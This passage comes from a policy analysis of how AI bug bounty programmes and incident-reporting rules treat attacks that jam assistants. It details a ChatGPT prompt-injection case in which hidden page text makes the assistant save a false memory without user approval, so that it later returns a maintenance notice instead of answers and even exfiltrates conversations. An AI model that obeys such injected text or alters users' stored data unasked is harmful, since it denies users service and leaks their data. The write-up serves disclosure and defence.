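When Microsoft (2023) introduced its severity classification for AI flaws, it put those that make a model respond slowly under its existing denial-of-service category. Useless answers instead come under prompt injection, where severity depends on the result. An injection is critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions without the user doing anything. An injection that only influences the model's output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. Planted refusals seem to fall into this last group.

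Neither kind of failure normally earns a reward under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays between $100 and $30,000 and whose rules were last revised in October 2026. The program excludes denial-of-service attacks, content-related issues, and injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Researchers can still report content problems through Microsoft's security portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact. Across its online services, Microsoft evaluates denial-of-service flaws that need few attacker resources case by case and may fix some of them. Planting one document takes very few resources, so jamming would be a natural candidate for a fix if Microsoft treated it as denial of service.

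Microsoft's Andrew Paverd explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the company wants reports of injections that harm other users, while one that makes the AI "behave slightly differently" may not meet the bar for a reward. Excluding denial of service also helps protect customers, because testing an overload attack on a live service can harm them. That reason is weaker for injected text, since a researcher can usually use their own account alone to show that it blocks an assistant.

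Google's rules put more weight on whether the damage lasts. In its first bounty criteria for AI, Google (2023) accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account. Its separate AI programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covers persistent denial of service and "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. These rules suggest that Google rewards some effects of an injection, but not the discovery that a model follows injected text.

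Google wants reports about content to go through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains that these reports include details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for diagnosis and "long-term, model-wide safety training". This process makes sense for a model that is too cautious in general, but it works less well for a jammed assistant, because the user may not know that anything is wrong and so may not report it.

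OpenAI has a security bounty and, since March 2026, a safety bounty for problems that may not qualify as security flaws. The safety programme accepts third-party prompt injection if the text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. Its announcement doesn't mention denial of service, but it allows rewards, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500.

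A reproducibility rule can exclude attacks that affect many users. A planted page that makes an assistant fail on 30% of attempts would fall below OpenAI's reproducibility threshold, but if 1,000 people a day asked a question that retrieved it, about 300 of them would get no answer each day.

Anthropic's model-safety bounties in 2024 and 2025 concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. Jamming exploits filters that block too much, and researchers have little reason to look for it when a company rewards only reports of filters that let too much through.

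*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) offers a general explanation for these differences, which is that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit systems that behave probabilistically and fall outside traditional threat models. Its examples of AI attacks include prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaking, but not slowdowns or denial of service.

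### The ChatGPT memory that blocked every answer

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the best-known dispute over this boundary on his blog in 2024. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he showed how a web page or an uploaded document could plant a false memory in a user's ChatGPT account. The attack had three steps:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read the page or document, which contained hidden instructions.
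2. ChatGPT followed the instructions and called its memory tool, without asking the user for approval. The note it saved said that the user liked every question answered with a maintenance notice.
3. ChatGPT loaded the note into later conversations and gave the notice in place of an answer.

A small "Memory updated" message appeared when ChatGPT saved the note, but a user could easily miss it. The assistant then failed in every new conversation, long after the user had left the page. To recover, the user had to find and delete the note or turn off the memory feature. Someone who believed the notice would have waited instead. Rehberger called this the first memory attack to cause a persistent denial of service for a user.

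Rehberger says OpenAI had called this kind of memory tampering a "model safety issue" rather than a security issue. He disagreed, and presented the post as evidence. In an older version of its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues don't fit a bounty programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed such reports to a feedback form, and excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further security impact that it could verify directly. The rules cover model issues in general and don't mention Rehberger's report.

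OpenAI's argument works well for the first half of the attack, because no single fix stops a model from following instructions in a web page. The second half looks much more like an ordinary security bug, because the software let text from an untrusted page change stored data in a user's account. OpenAI could have fixed this by requiring the user's approval before ChatGPT saved a memory prompted by outside material. The stored change also turned one bad reply into a lasting loss of service.

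In September 2024 Rehberger went further and used a planted memory to send a victim's conversations to his own server. OpenAI then closed the route the data took out of the ChatGPT app for Mac. The attack evidently received more attention once it threatened confidentiality than it had as a loss of availability.

OpenAI has since treated prompt injection more as a security matter. It filed *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, under "Security" on its website. Its 2026 safety bounty also lets staff reroute reports between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one no longer necessarily loses the report. It is less clear whether the maintenance notice would earn a reward today. OpenAI would have to regard saving the note as a harmful action or accept the report under its case-by-case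 rule, and the approval step would help to satisfy that rule. Google's category of persistent manipulation fits the attack almost exactly, while Microsoft's Copilot programme could reject it as either denial of service or a content issue.

### Worse answers as an incident

Providers sometimes treat a fall in answer quality as an incident even when no contract requires it. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third interfered with how servers chose the most likely next tokens.

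No attacker caused the three bugs, and the servers kept returning replies, so the bugs would not have counted as downtime under an error-code rule like Google's. Anthropic still investigated and fixed them, and explained the causes publicly. Its own evaluations had missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. An attack that spoils a small share of replies could go unnoticed for the same reason.

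During the Gemini outage of February 2026, customers saw overload errors. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, Google's preliminary explanation was that a configuration change caused the safety-filtering service behind all Gemini models to fail on certain requests. An attacker who triggers a safety filter on purpose instead causes refusals, which an uptime figure would miss.

Slow service can also count as an incident. Microsoft issued a review of problems with its Azure OpenAI service on 29 May 2026. Pingoru's *Microsoft incident · via Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI)* (2026) lists the problems, which lasted almost seven and a half hours, as "Latency and intermittent failures".

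### Incident-reporting rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to report serious incidents to regulators. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't include slow or useless answers, so jamming an assistant would count only if the missing answer contributed to one of these outcomes, for instance because a nurse didn't receive a warning about a drug.

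The EU's cybersecurity rules come closer to covering the failures described here. Under a European Commission regulation of October 2024, a cloud provider must report an incident if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report an incident that limits availability for more than an hour for over 5% of its users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. According to the regulation's preamble, availability is limited when a service is considerably slower than usual or some of its functions don't work.

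That wording could cover a flood of long requests that slows an assistant for everyone, if the assistant's provider counts as a cloud provider. It might also cover an attack that disables web search. A single planted document that stops answers about ACME would almost never affect 5% of a cloud provider's users, so the company that runs the assistant would probably have to find the problem itself.
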